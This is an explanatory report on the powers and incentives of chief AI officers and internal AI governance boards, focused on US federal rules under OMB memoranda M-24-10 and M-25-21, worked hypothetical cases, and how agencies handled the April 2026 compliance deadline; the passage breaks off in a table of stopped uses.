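# The authority and incentives of chief AI officers and internal AI governance boards

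## Chief AI officers, AI review boards and the kinds of power they can hold

A chief AI officer (CAIO) is the senior official who leads an organisation's use of artificial intelligence, its oversight of that use, or both. An AI review board is an internal group that examines AI projects or models before or after they go into use. President Biden ordered US federal agencies to name chief AI officers in 2023, and many companies have since created the same post or set up their own boards. Some of these officers and boards can stop a deployment, while others can only advise on it, and the title alone does not show which power they hold.

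### What the officer and the board do

A federal CAIO coordinates the agency's use of AI, promotes new uses and manages the risks, according to the official guidance reproduced in GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. On an ordinary day, the officer might update the agency's inventory of AI uses, meet with an office that wants a chatbot for its helpline, and argue about whether staff may paste case files into a commercial assistant. The officer might also read the test report on a tool that picks sites for inspection and draft two pages of the agency's AI strategy. Very little of this work involves refusing anything. The duties to promote AI and to police it can conflict on a single project.

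A review board considers one project or model at a time. Its members ask what the system is for, what data it uses, how the team tested it, who is harmed when it makes a mistake and what a person can do about a wrong output. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that a board at a company building the most advanced systems could also advise the directors, oversee model releases, help to assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. They mention a power to veto or delay a deployment only as something a board might have. They also warn that if a board helps with risk assessment, other teams may come to rely on it and do their own checks less thoroughly.

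The largest US agencies must also convene an AI governance board, where senior officials steer the agency's use of AI as a whole. An official at deputy secretary level chairs the board.

Chief AI officers (CAIOs) and AI review boards overlap with older roles. A chief information officer (CIO) runs the organisation's computer systems and answers for their cost, reliability and security. A CAIO also has to ask whether a system's output should influence a given decision at all. Often one person is "dual-hatted", holding both jobs, as at the Commerce and Labor departments. A compliance officer checks conduct against the law and internal rules, and may not object to a lawful tool that treats people badly. Internal auditors check whether the organisation's controls work, which would include the review board if the company has one.

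A company's board of directors is different from an AI review board. Directors set the company's priorities, oversee its risks and can replace its senior executives. Many of them work part-time, as Schuett and colleagues point out, and rely on what management tells them. A review board can therefore give them an independent source of information, though it usually cannot force them to act on it.

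### Where the posts came from

The nearest precedent is the chief privacy officer, a post that already existed at technology companies in the early 2000s. Jules Polonetsky, who held it at DoubleClick and then at AOL, told Axios in May 2024 that the new AI officers would need their own tools, staff and authority, and that without them such roles "can just be for show".

AI companies began with boards. Several had some kind of ethics board by the late 2010s, with mixed results from the start. Microsoft's AETHER committee advises the company's leadership. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversees its human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but they concern content on Facebook and Instagram. Google closed an outside advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing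 it, and most members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022.

The federal government opted for a named official, the chief AI officer (CAIO). After Biden's 2023 order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, spelled out the CAIO's duties in 2024. By July of that year at least 57 agencies had appointed one, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but an April 2025 OMB memorandum kept both the officers and the governance boards. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI), with the legal definition unchanged, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Some officers, including those at the Treasury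 and the Federal Trade Commission, are therefore now called chief SI officers.

Companies took up the title quickly. Digital Journal's *The Chief AI Officer rush is an ownership question* (2026) reports that three in four organisations had a CAIO by June 2026, though this is very unlikely to be true of small firms. The article also reports that the CIO still answers to the board of directors for AI. Similarly, an IBM study (2026) found that company CAIOs are well placed to see where AI creates value, but few control the decisions needed to act on it.

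### One tool from proposal to launch

In a hypothetical case, an agency that pays housing assistance has 40,000 applications waiting. Its programme office wants to buy a tool that scores how likely each applicant is to qualify. Applicants with high scores get their money within a week. A caseworker checks the others by hand, which takes three months. A family that qualifies but gets a low score therefore waits three months for help with its rent, although the programme office points out that the tool never denies an application.

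Six powers can affect this project. They are easy to confuse, and the clearest way to tell them apart is by what the programme office may do after someone has used one.

| Power | What the holder can do | What the programme office can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion for or against the tool | Launch anyway |
| Demand a review | Make the office submit the tool and its test results | Launch after the review, whatever the reviewers found |
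| Hold | Delay the launch until the office meets named conditions | Meet the conditions, then launch |
| Veto | Refuse the launch | Nothing, unless someone with stated authority overrules the refusal |
| Waive | Decide in writing that a required safeguard need not apply to this tool | Launch without that safeguard |
| Override | Go ahead despite a refusal, a hold or contrary advice | Launch |

When a programme office proposes buying an AI system, it first has to decide how to describe it. If it writes "workflow software" on the purchase form, a chief AI officer (CAIO) who can only advise may never hear of the project. A veto doesn't help either, because the CAIO can't refuse a project they don't know about. The power to demand a review helps if the CAIO can also learn about purchases without relying on the programme office, for example by receiving a copy of every software contract.

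The label also matters because federal rules reserve their strictest safeguards, the minimum practices, for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The minimum practices include testing before use and a written assessment of the tool's impact. The programme office will argue that its score is not a principal basis for decisions, because a caseworker looks at every doubtful file. Whoever rules on that argument will largely determine which safeguards apply to the tool.

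The vendor reports that the tool agreed with caseworkers on 94% of old applications. The CAIO asks who the applicants in the other 6% are, and nobody has looked. A CAIO who can only advise can recommend a test that separates applicants by type of income, but the programme office, whose money expires on 30 September, can ignore the recommendation and carry on. A CAIO with the power to demand a review can get the data and find the answer, but the launch can still go ahead the next morning.

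A hold delays the launch until the office has run the test. Suppose the office runs it in five weeks and finds that the tool gives low scores to 4 per cent of qualifying applicants with steady wages and to 15 per cent of those with irregular earnings. The hold ends despite this gap, because its only condition was that the office run a test. Had the CAIO written "until the gap is below three percentage points", the hold would still be in force. The strength of a hold therefore depends largely on how its author words the condition.

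A waiver works at the same stage, but it lets a tool go ahead. If the test by type of income is compulsory, an official with the power to waive it can sign a page saying that it would delay urgent payments, and the office launches on time. There is no refusal to override, and the paperwork appears to be in order. An officer who alone can grant waivers can also decline to sign one, which in effect blocks the tool until the office does the test. This is close to a veto as long as the test is compulsory and somebody enforces it.

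The office now proposes to launch the tool with the 15 per cent error and fix it later. A named official must first make a formal decision, called risk acceptance, that the tool may be used despite the remaining risks. If the CAIO only advises, the head of the programme accepts the risk and records the CAIO's objection in the file. If the CAIO has a veto, the tool stays off unless an official such as the deputy secretary overrides it.

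A veto that the deputy secretary can overrule still gives the CAIO more power than an advisory role, because it changes what happens when the deputy secretary does nothing. A tool that the CAIO has only advised against still launches, while one the CAIO has vetoed stays blocked unless the person who wants it persuades a senior official to approve the launch in their own name. This difference matters because busy people do nothing about most things. It almost disappears if the official who can overrule the veto is the same one who asked for the tool.

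**After the launch.** In the fourth month, legal aid lawyers start to complain. The power to refuse a launch no longer helps, and the CAIO needs a separate power to suspend a running system. By now the agency has paid the vendor and moved half its caseworkers to other duties, so switching the tool off would put thousands of eligible families back in the three-month queue.

### Formal and real authority

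The table lists formal rights, which can differ from control in practice. The classic account of this difference is Aghion and Tirole's (1997) *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate. But she will refrain if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, because overruling him without that knowledge risks a worse choice. He then has real authority, because she approves what he proposes.

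In their model a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The candidates look alike until somebody studies them, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. The superior expects to gain

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her own favourite project, E the chance that she learns enough to choose it, and e the chance that the subordinate learns enough to propose his. The fraction α, somewhere between 0 and 1, is how much of B she can expect from his favourite. It measures how far their interests agree. The last term is the cost of her attention. The first term covers the cases in which she knows and decides. In the second she doesn't know, he does, and she signs.

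An example with invented numbers illustrates the second term. Suppose a review board with a full veto properly studies one project in ten, and teams know their own tools well nine times in ten. Out of 100 projects, the board decides 10 based on its own study. Another 81 go through because a team proposed them (0.9 × 0.9 of the total), and the last 9 don't proceed because nobody knows enough about them. If the board and the team would want the same thing seven times in ten, the board would have decided about 24 of those 81 differently had it studied them, even though its charter gave it the same power over them as over the 10 it did study.

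More diligence would remedy this, but the superior often has little reason to supply it. In the model, her gain from a little more study is (1 − αe)B, which falls as she trusts the subordinate more and as he works harder. A board that respects the programme office will therefore reasonably read less of what it sends. Attention also becomes harder to supply as the total workload grows, so each project added to the agenda reduces the attention given to the others. Aghion and Tirole also show that the shorter a project's useful life, the more cursory the check, and that a superior with enough trust in the subordinate doesn't check at all. A programme office whose money expires on 30 September is therefore in a strong position, even if it didn't plan to be.

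Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in overload as well as a drawback. Subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects, and in their model a firm always does better when its superiors are somewhat overstretched. That trade-off may be reasonable for a company choosing product lines, but it is a poor one for a review board, whose whole purpose is to catch projects that should not go through.

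By the same reasoning, an adviser can be powerful. Suppose the deputy secretary has twenty minutes for the housing tool, and the CAIO is the only person in the building who has seen the 15 per cent figure and can explain it. The CAIO has no formal power, but a deputy secretary who trusts the CAIO's motives will probably follow the advice, for the same reason that an uninformed board follows a project team. The CAIO's knowledge won't help much if the deputy secretary thinks the CAIO objects to everything.

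In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the uninformed superior signs everything because a project she wouldn't have chosen is still no worse for her than no project. They note in a footnote that this changes if one of the likely proposals would do her real damage. She can then refuse to sign until the subordinate shows that his project is not the damaging one. Suppose a tool is worth 1 if it works, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it does harm. If the harm is 10, approving it unread is still a gain on average (0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45). If the harm is 30, approval is a loss on average (0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55), and a board that knows nothing about the tool should say no until it learns more. A veto can therefore be very useful to an uninformed board, provided that the board refuses by default when it gets no evidence and that the evidence it accepts is what economists call "hard", meaning that the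 board can verify it. Test data might meet that standard, but a vendor's summary slide does not.

However, the model also predicts that a subordinate who can be overruled will sometimes withhold information. He shares what he knows if a better-informed superior is likely to choose something he finds acceptable, and withholds it if their aims are far apart. A programme office that expects a refusal therefore has good reason to describe an AI system as "workflow software" on the form. Some people take this as an argument for advisory boards, to which teams may speak more freely. The argument has some force where submission is voluntary, but it is much weaker where the organisation makes submission compulsory and the officer can check it against purchase records.

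The paper's brief discussion of several superiors gives reasons both for and against preferring a board to a single officer. When several people share the benefit of a good check, each tends to leave the reading to the others, and a clever subordinate can play board members off against each other. But if the members have different aims and each has a veto, a refusal becomes more likely, and each member has more reason to read the file rather than take a colleague's word for it. The voting rule may therefore matter as much as the choice between an officer and a board.

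The model also applies to the housing tool's fourth month. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who lets the subordinate start a project without approval and can stop it later, but only at some loss to herself. She stops it only if letting it run would cause her a greater loss. An agency that moves its main check from before the launch to after it will therefore tolerate more harm, even if its rules still give the officer the same power to stop a project.

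Aghion and Tirole don't test this theory on data, and they admit that real authority is hard to measure. They also assume that the superior herself gains or loses from the project. The families who wait three months for rent are outside the model, and a CAIO who loses nothing when they wait has less reason to study the tool than the formula implies.

### What an assessor asks

Someone who wants to know whether a particular officer or board can stop a risky deployment can take the matter in this order.

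1. **What must teams submit?** Find out who decides that a project counts as AI, or as high-impact AI, and whether the reviewer can discover projects that nobody sent in.

2. **Who may refuse?** Look for a named person or body and a verb. "Reviews", "consults" and "provides input" are all words for advice. If the power is a hold, read the condition that ends it.

3. **Who may overrule the refusal?** It matters whether that person has to sign and give reasons, and whether the same person wanted the project in the first place. Ask also who can waive the safeguards, since a waiver makes an override unnecessary.

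4. **Whom does the officer answer to?** An officer who works for the head of the programme is refusing the boss.

5. **What does the organisation reward the officer for?** If the bonus or the next promotion depends on the number of AI tools in use, each refusal costs the officer something.

6. **What has the officer or board refused?** The refusal rate, the share of submitted projects that a reviewer turns down, is the natural thing to ask for and is easy to misread. Aghion and Tirole warn that a count of overrulings leaves out the projects that people never proposed because they knew the answer. A rate of zero fits a board that everyone fears and a board that everyone ignores. To tell them apart, ask for projects that teams withdrew or changed after a first conversation, with dates and documents.

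7. **What happened to the people who refused?** Get names, and find out where they work now.

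## What US federal rules allow a chief AI officer to do

Whether a federal chief AI officer (CAIO) can refuse a deployment depends first on M-25-21, a memorandum from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets the current rules for every executive agency, including the independent regulators, and gives the CAIO many duties but few powers.

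A CAIO can carry out most of the duties well without refusing anything. The officer promotes AI, advises the head of the agency, represents the agency on outside councils, keeps the inventory of AI uses and gives guidance on AI spending. On risk, the officer must set up processes for deciding which uses are high-impact, measuring how those uses perform and having someone independent review them. The officer also oversees the agency's compliance. Vought adds that CAIOs must have "the necessary authority" for their duties, but running a review process doesn't require the authority to reject the uses reviewed.

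### The decisions that belong to the officer

The CAIO can declare a use of AI high-impact. M-25-21 lists fifteen groups of purposes that are presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, federal hiring, and applications for benefits and public housing. An official who thinks that a listed use falls outside the definition must write down the reasons and notify the CAIO. The official doesn't need the CAIO's agreement, but the CAIO may revisit the decision at any time and rule that the use is high-impact, in which case the minimum practices apply.

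A sponsor could try to avoid even the notice. Read literally, the list covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so a sponsor could argue that it never included a tool that merely assists a caseworker. That reading can't be right, because the notice rule would apply to almost nothing. A sponsor could also claim that the system isn't AI at all. M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so the words "workflow software" on a purchase form can have a legal effect. The CAIO would then have no written determination to revisit.

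A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the CAIO has certified that it may go ahead. The agency must also let people opt in or out when possible, and must still apply the practices where practicable. Vought's memo doesn't define "limited". A CAIO could reasonably certify a six-week trial in one office and turn down an eighteen-month trial in forty offices. The sponsor of the longer trial could still launch it by following the minimum practices in full.

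Only the CAIO can waive a minimum practice, and only for a specific AI application or component. The CAIO must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might apply if a long test kept a working safety device out of use. The second is much looser, since most programme offices regard their operations as critical.

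The CAIO must consult other relevant officials about a waiver, though the text doesn't require them to agree, and can't delegate the decision to a subordinate. Each waiver must be recertified every year, and the CAIO may revoke it at any time. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the CAIO must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows, or state publicly that it has none. The same publication rule covers decisions that a listed use is not high-impact.

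An agency can involve people besides the CAIO in the waiver process. Langevin (2026) reports in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, sends waiver requests to a senior internal board as well as to the CAIO.

### The duty to stop and the signature for the risk

In M-25-21, Vought writes that if a high-impact use of AI does not comply with the minimum practices, "the agency must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This is the memorandum's firmest rule on stopping AI use, and it binds the agency as a whole. The sentence introducing the rule makes "agencies and their CAIOs" responsible for carrying it out, but the memorandum doesn't specify who gives the order or what happens if a programme office ignores it.

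Compliance requires seven minimum practices. The agency must test the AI before use and prepare a plan to reduce its risks, complete an impact assessment, monitor the AI in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a review or appeal, and give users and the public a way to comment. Several of these duties apply only "where feasible" or "when appropriate".

The impact assessment must include an independent review by someone at the agency who did not take part in developing the AI. Any comments from the reviewer go into the file and to the person who will accept the risk. The reviewer cannot reject the AI, and the person accepting the risk can complete the acceptance by signing, without answering the comments.

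Vought tells agencies to let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk, and encourages them to choose officials who answer for mission results. For the housing tool, that would probably be someone in the programme office that wants to buy it. The argument for this arrangement is that such officials know the work, see the effects of delay, and will have to deal with any failure. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning about informed subordinates also supports it. But the review exists to protect qualifying families who get a low score and wait three months, and an official who answers for the speed of payments has less reason to worry about them.

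Risk acceptance under M-25-21 does not replace the separate process by which agencies authorise their computer systems. An official who has the power to refuse that authorisation can still do so, whatever the chief AI officer thinks of the tool.

### Whether these powers add up to a veto

This account may understate the CAIO's power, because the officer can block a tool without an explicit veto. Suppose the CAIO declares the housing tool high-impact, so the programme office must follow all seven practices. If the tool doesn't comply, and the CAIO refuses both to grant a waiver and to certify a pilot, the agency must not use it. Nobody below the CAIO can undo any of these decisions.

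Each step in this argument is sound, but the CAIO's block lasts only until the programme office completes the required practices, which it can do without the CAIO's consent. Vought wrote the conditions for lifting the block, and most of them require the agency to do something rather than achieve a result. For example, the agency must test the tool, but M-25-21 sets no pass mark. If the test shows that the tool gives low scores to 15 per cent of qualifying applicants with irregular earnings, the office can still meet the conditions by recording the figure, describing its plan to reduce the harm, obtaining the independent review and finding an official to sign.

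M-25-21 also requires agencies to stop using a high-impact AI "if proper risk mitigation is not possible". A CAIO could argue that a 15 per cent error with no foreseeable remedy meets that description. The programme office would reply that a caseworker mitigates the risk by checking every low score by hand. M-25-21 doesn't specify who decides between them. The CAIO's duty to oversee compliance supports a claim to decide, but an official with a budget and a deadline is unlikely to accept authority that is only inferred from the word "oversee".

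A hold can still end a project, because the programme office's money expires on 30 September and a proper test that starts in August may run past that date. The signature can also be an obstacle. If the independent reviewer has written that the tool will delay rent money for hundreds of families, the official who accepts the risk does so with that comment on file. If no official will sign, the assessment remains incomplete and the tool stays off. A CAIO may achieve more by making sure that the reviewer is competent and writes plainly than by arguing about the extent of the CAIO's own authority.

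M-25-21 provides no procedure for overruling the CAIO. It names nobody who can reverse the CAIO's reclassification or grant a waiver the CAIO has refused, so those decisions are formally final inside the agency. However, the agency head designates the CAIO and can designate someone else, as long as the agency tells OMB within 30 days. The new officer can then sign the waiver. Replacing the officer is a clumsy way to override a refusal, but it doesn't require the agency head to explain in writing why the first officer was wrong.

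An agency head can give the CAIO a veto. Vought encourages agencies to add their own practices to the minimum, and an internal policy could require the CAIO's signature before any high-impact launch. Assessing a particular agency therefore requires reading its own AI policy as well as M-25-21.

### The governance board

Every agency named in the Chief Financial Officers Act must convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, and the CAIO is vice-chair. Its members must represent the offices responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. When the subject concerns them, the board must add people from areas such as procurement, human resources and program evaluation, and from the program offices that will run the AI. It should consult outside experts as needed. An agency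 may assign all of the board's work to an existing committee.

The board's task is to "coordinate and govern issues related to the use of AI". M-25-21 doesn't require anyone to submit a project to the board and sets no voting rule, so it gives the board no power of its own to turn down a tool. The chair may well have that power, because a deputy secretary can usually give orders to a programme office. For a CAIO who wants to stop a tool, the board is mainly useful as a place to make the case to the chair with the privacy and civil rights offices present. This is a strong position if the deputy secretary is sympathetic. But if the deputy secretary has promised the tool to Congress by the autumn, the board probably won't discuss it, even though the CAIO is vice-chair.

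### What the officer could do under the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024), which the Biden administration's OMB director issued in March 2024. M-24-10 gave the CAIO somewhat more authority than M-25-21 does.

| Matter | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
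| Who can take a listed use out of the category | Only the CAIO, after a written risk assessment and with a report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO; the CAIO can reverse the decision |
| Waivers | The CAIO, on two grounds | The CAIO, on the same two grounds |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if the CAIO certifies them and they meet the other conditions |
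| AI that does not comply | The CAIO works with other officials to set up controls that keep the agency from using it | The agency must discontinue it; the CAIO oversees compliance |
| Independent review | By the CAIO, an oversight board or a testing office | By anyone in the agency who did not help to develop the AI |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024, with one extension of up to a year if OMB agreed | 3 April 2026 |
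| Full board meetings | At least twice a year, with the deputy secretary present | No set frequency |
| Lowest grade for a CAIO at smaller agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |

The second row matters most. Under M-24-10, a face-matching or benefits tool stayed in its risk category until the CAIO personally removed it. Under M-25-21, the sponsor's side can remove it, and it stays out unless the CAIO intervenes. A diligent CAIO can reach the same result under either rule. But if the CAIO is busy, new to the job, or doesn't review the removal, the tool loses safeguards that would still have applied under M-24-10.

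Young also told agencies not to use an AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, or if tests failed to show that it would work and that the agency had dealt with the risks sufficiently. M-25-21 still requires the tests and the description of benefits and harms, but leaves out both prohibitions. For rights-impacting AI, Young also required agencies to test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, notify people of adverse decisions, and offer a human alternative where practicable. The current rules require agencies to document possible effects on civil rights and to offer an appeal when appropriate. An AI therefore has to meet fewer conditions than before to avoid being held back by the CAIO.

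The two grounds for a waiver are worded the same in both memoranda, although Langevin describes the new standard as broader and more permissive. The advice around them has changed. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025) summarizing the new policy, the White House described CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy", and promised no "new layers of approvals". A fact sheet can't take away a power that the memorandum gives, but it shows how the White House would like CAIOs to use that power. An officer who repeatedly refuses waivers may therefore have to explain why the refusals don't add bureaucracy.

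Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, see the same change across the administration's orders, memoranda and appointments. They call the Biden approach "governance-led adoption" and the Trump approach "adoption-led governance", and expect the change to weaken the officials who review and oversee AI. They base this forecast on documents and the career histories of 26 council members and did not count decisions, but it is consistent with the clauses that Vought changed.

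### The legal footing of the post

The post of CAIO is based on executive policy, first Biden's order and, since Trump revoked it, M-25-21, which told agency heads to "retain or designate" an officer. Congress has legislated on some related matters. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, and the Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories of AI uses. FedScoop reported that the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would have written the officer into statute, passed a Senate committee in July 2023 and that a companion bill was introduced in the House in June 2024. There is no sign that it became law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI law by January 2026, on intimate images published without consent. The tracker is selective, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

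A future OMB director could therefore shrink or abolish the post with another memorandum. No director had done so by the summer of 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which then ran to 24 June, contained no replacement for M-25-21. A later memorandum on the list, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers buying large language models. In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, was still telling agencies how to apply M-25-21, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

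At the largest federal agencies, the chief information officer (CIO), rather than the CAIO, can stop the purchase of an AI tool outright, for any reason the CIO can defend to the agency head. By statute, these agencies may not sign a contract for IT unless the CIO has reviewed and approved it, as Vought (2026) reminded agencies in a March 2026 memorandum, *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology*. The memorandum also told these CIOs to report the contracts they approve to OMB every month from May to October 2026. A CAIO who is also the CIO has this power as CIO. The power doesn't cover tools that the agency's own staff build without a contract.

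### Where the rules do not reach

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, broadly a computer system for intelligence, military command or similar work. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the rules on high-impact AI, which include the minimum practices, the waivers and the CAIO's power to reclassify, although Vought encourages them to follow the practices. An intelligence agency can therefore have a CAIO who holds none of the three powers.

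The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to AI used as a component of national security systems and provided for cataloguing and monitoring high-impact uses. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, along with its associated guidance. It called for a new governance policy within 90 days, or by early September, that is as consistent with M-25-21 as is "appropriate". It also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. It does not mention CAIOs. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the new memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional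 rights.

People outside government can't enforce M-25-21 either. Vought states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. A family that waits three months for rent because an agency skipped the test can't sue the agency for breaking the memorandum, though it may have a claim under another law. OMB is responsible for enforcement and can ask for documents and hold periodic reviews, but M-25-21 lists no penalty for an agency that ignores it. When the memorandum came out, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told MeriTalk that the "true test" would be how OMB worked with agencies to carry it out.

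### A face-matching tool under the rules

Suppose the fraud investigators at a benefits agency want to buy a tool that compares a face from a security camera with 2 million photographs on file and returns the ten closest matches. An analyst looks at the ten and passes one name, or none, to an investigator. The agency's chief AI officer and chief information officer are different people. The figures that follow are invented.

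The tool fits two entries on the list of presumed high-impact uses: identifying criminal suspects and using biometric identification in law enforcement. The head of investigations, who is the sponsor, writes to the CAIO that the tool is not high-impact because it only suggests names and a trained analyst makes the choice. Unless the CAIO acts, that letter is enough for the agency to launch the tool without any of the minimum practices once it has a contract.

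The sponsor can use an argument from OPM. In its August 2026 advice on hiring, FedScoop reports, OPM took the view that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM added that having a human present is not enough, because the official's review has to supply the decision's "own justification". Anex-Ries objected that, under this view, a tool can greatly influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards.

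The sponsor's argument is weak even on OPM's terms. The tool chooses the ten faces out of 2 million that the analyst sees. She can judge whether one of them resembles the man on the camera, but she has no separate reason to suspect any of the ten. If the investigator opens a case because of her choice, the match is the basis for it. The answer might be different if investigators already had a suspect from bank records and used the tool only to check. Under M-25-21, AI can also be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The CAIO therefore rules that the tool is high-impact, and needs nobody's permission to do so.

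The sponsor now proposes a year-long pilot in all twelve regional offices. The CAIO declines to certify it because the twelve offices make up the whole agency and the people in the photographs could not opt out. The sponsor then asks for a waiver from testing, arguing that a fraud ring is costing the agency $2 million a month and that the delay would impede critical operations. This request is harder to refuse, but the CAIO refuses it after asking how many of the ring's members the agency could identify without the tool and learning that it already knows most of them.

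The agency then tests the tool, which puts the wrong person first in 3 per cent of searches. Analysts catch two thirds of those errors. Investigators expect to run 6,000 searches a year, so the tool would make 180 errors and they would pursue 60 people by mistake. The independent reviewer writes that 60 is too many. The sponsor responds with a rule that nobody may open a case without a second piece of evidence, and describes it in the assessment as mitigation. The agency sets up monitoring, training and an appeal route. Four months after the CAIO's ruling, the head of investigations, who is authorised to accept risk for this programme, signs to accept it.

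The CAIO still thinks the tool is too dangerous, because the second piece of evidence can be as weak as an address in the same city. But the tool now complies, and M-25-21 gives the CAIO no further decision to make. The CAIO can take the reviewer's comments to the deputy secretary, who chairs the governance board and can order the investigators to wait. If the agency hasn't yet signed the contract, the CAIO can also try to persuade the CIO not to approve it.

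## How federal agencies have used these powers

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Several agencies paused, retired or withdrew some uses around that date. No published account attributes any of these decisions to a CAIO or a governance board. Reporters could trace only one act to a CAIO, a waiver that let a tool run without one of the safeguards.

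Most of the evidence comes from the inventories in which agencies list their own uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories, including 445 that agencies had labelled high-impact. Agencies had left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed. An agency may test a tool and forget to record it, so the gap in the safeguards themselves was probably smaller. Still, most agencies had safeguards to finish, or at least document, in the few months before the deadline.

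### What agencies did at the deadline

For its April 2026 article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The Labor Department replied that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of federal standards. It didn't say how many, and its new inventory lists only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from text. NASA also said it had removed uses that didn't meet the requirements.

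Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in all the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. If all 94 were running before, VA withdrew about 4 per cent of them. That is the closest figure to a refusal rate in the federal record, but it is a poor substitute because nobody outside VA knows whether the four failed a test or were no longer useful. A tool moved back to pre-deployment can also return once the agency finishes the paperwork.

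Two agencies instead changed the labels on AI tools from high-impact to not high-impact. The Energy Department did so in April for Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, two Microsoft products used at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same for an AI system for managing records. The new labels may well be right, since an assistant that drafts emails doesn't decide who gets benefits. But the agencies changed the labels just as they would otherwise have had to apply the safeguards or switch the tools off. The Energy Department didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

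Other agencies kept using tools that lacked some safeguards. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. State could argue that an appeal process wasn't appropriate for them, which M-25-21 allows. NASA has less of an excuse, because the independent review is a compulsory part of the impact assessment. M-25-21 required NASA to stop using the tool unless it had a waiver, and FedScoop reports neither a waiver nor a stop.

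Some agencies' answers can't be checked. The General Services Administration said it hadn't needed to terminate any AI uses, but its inventory doesn't sort them by risk. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses in the first place.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Transportation had already described a committee that advises its CAIO on risks to safety and rights and reports to the governance board, as well as a compulsory database of decisions and waivers, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). Before the deadline, FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that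 several Justice components had yet to complete the required assessments. DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

### Stops without an author

DHS published its updated AI inventory in July. By then it had more than 50 high-impact uses and had generally filled in the safeguard sections, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It had also retired four uses since January, including two high-impact tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). One was the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their cases were pending. The other was a résumé screener that ICE had started using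 only in January 2026.

The table below sets out the main stops alongside the Los Alamos waiver.

| Use | What changed | Reason reported | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified uses at Labor | Paused or discontinued | Fell short of federal standards | Not stated |
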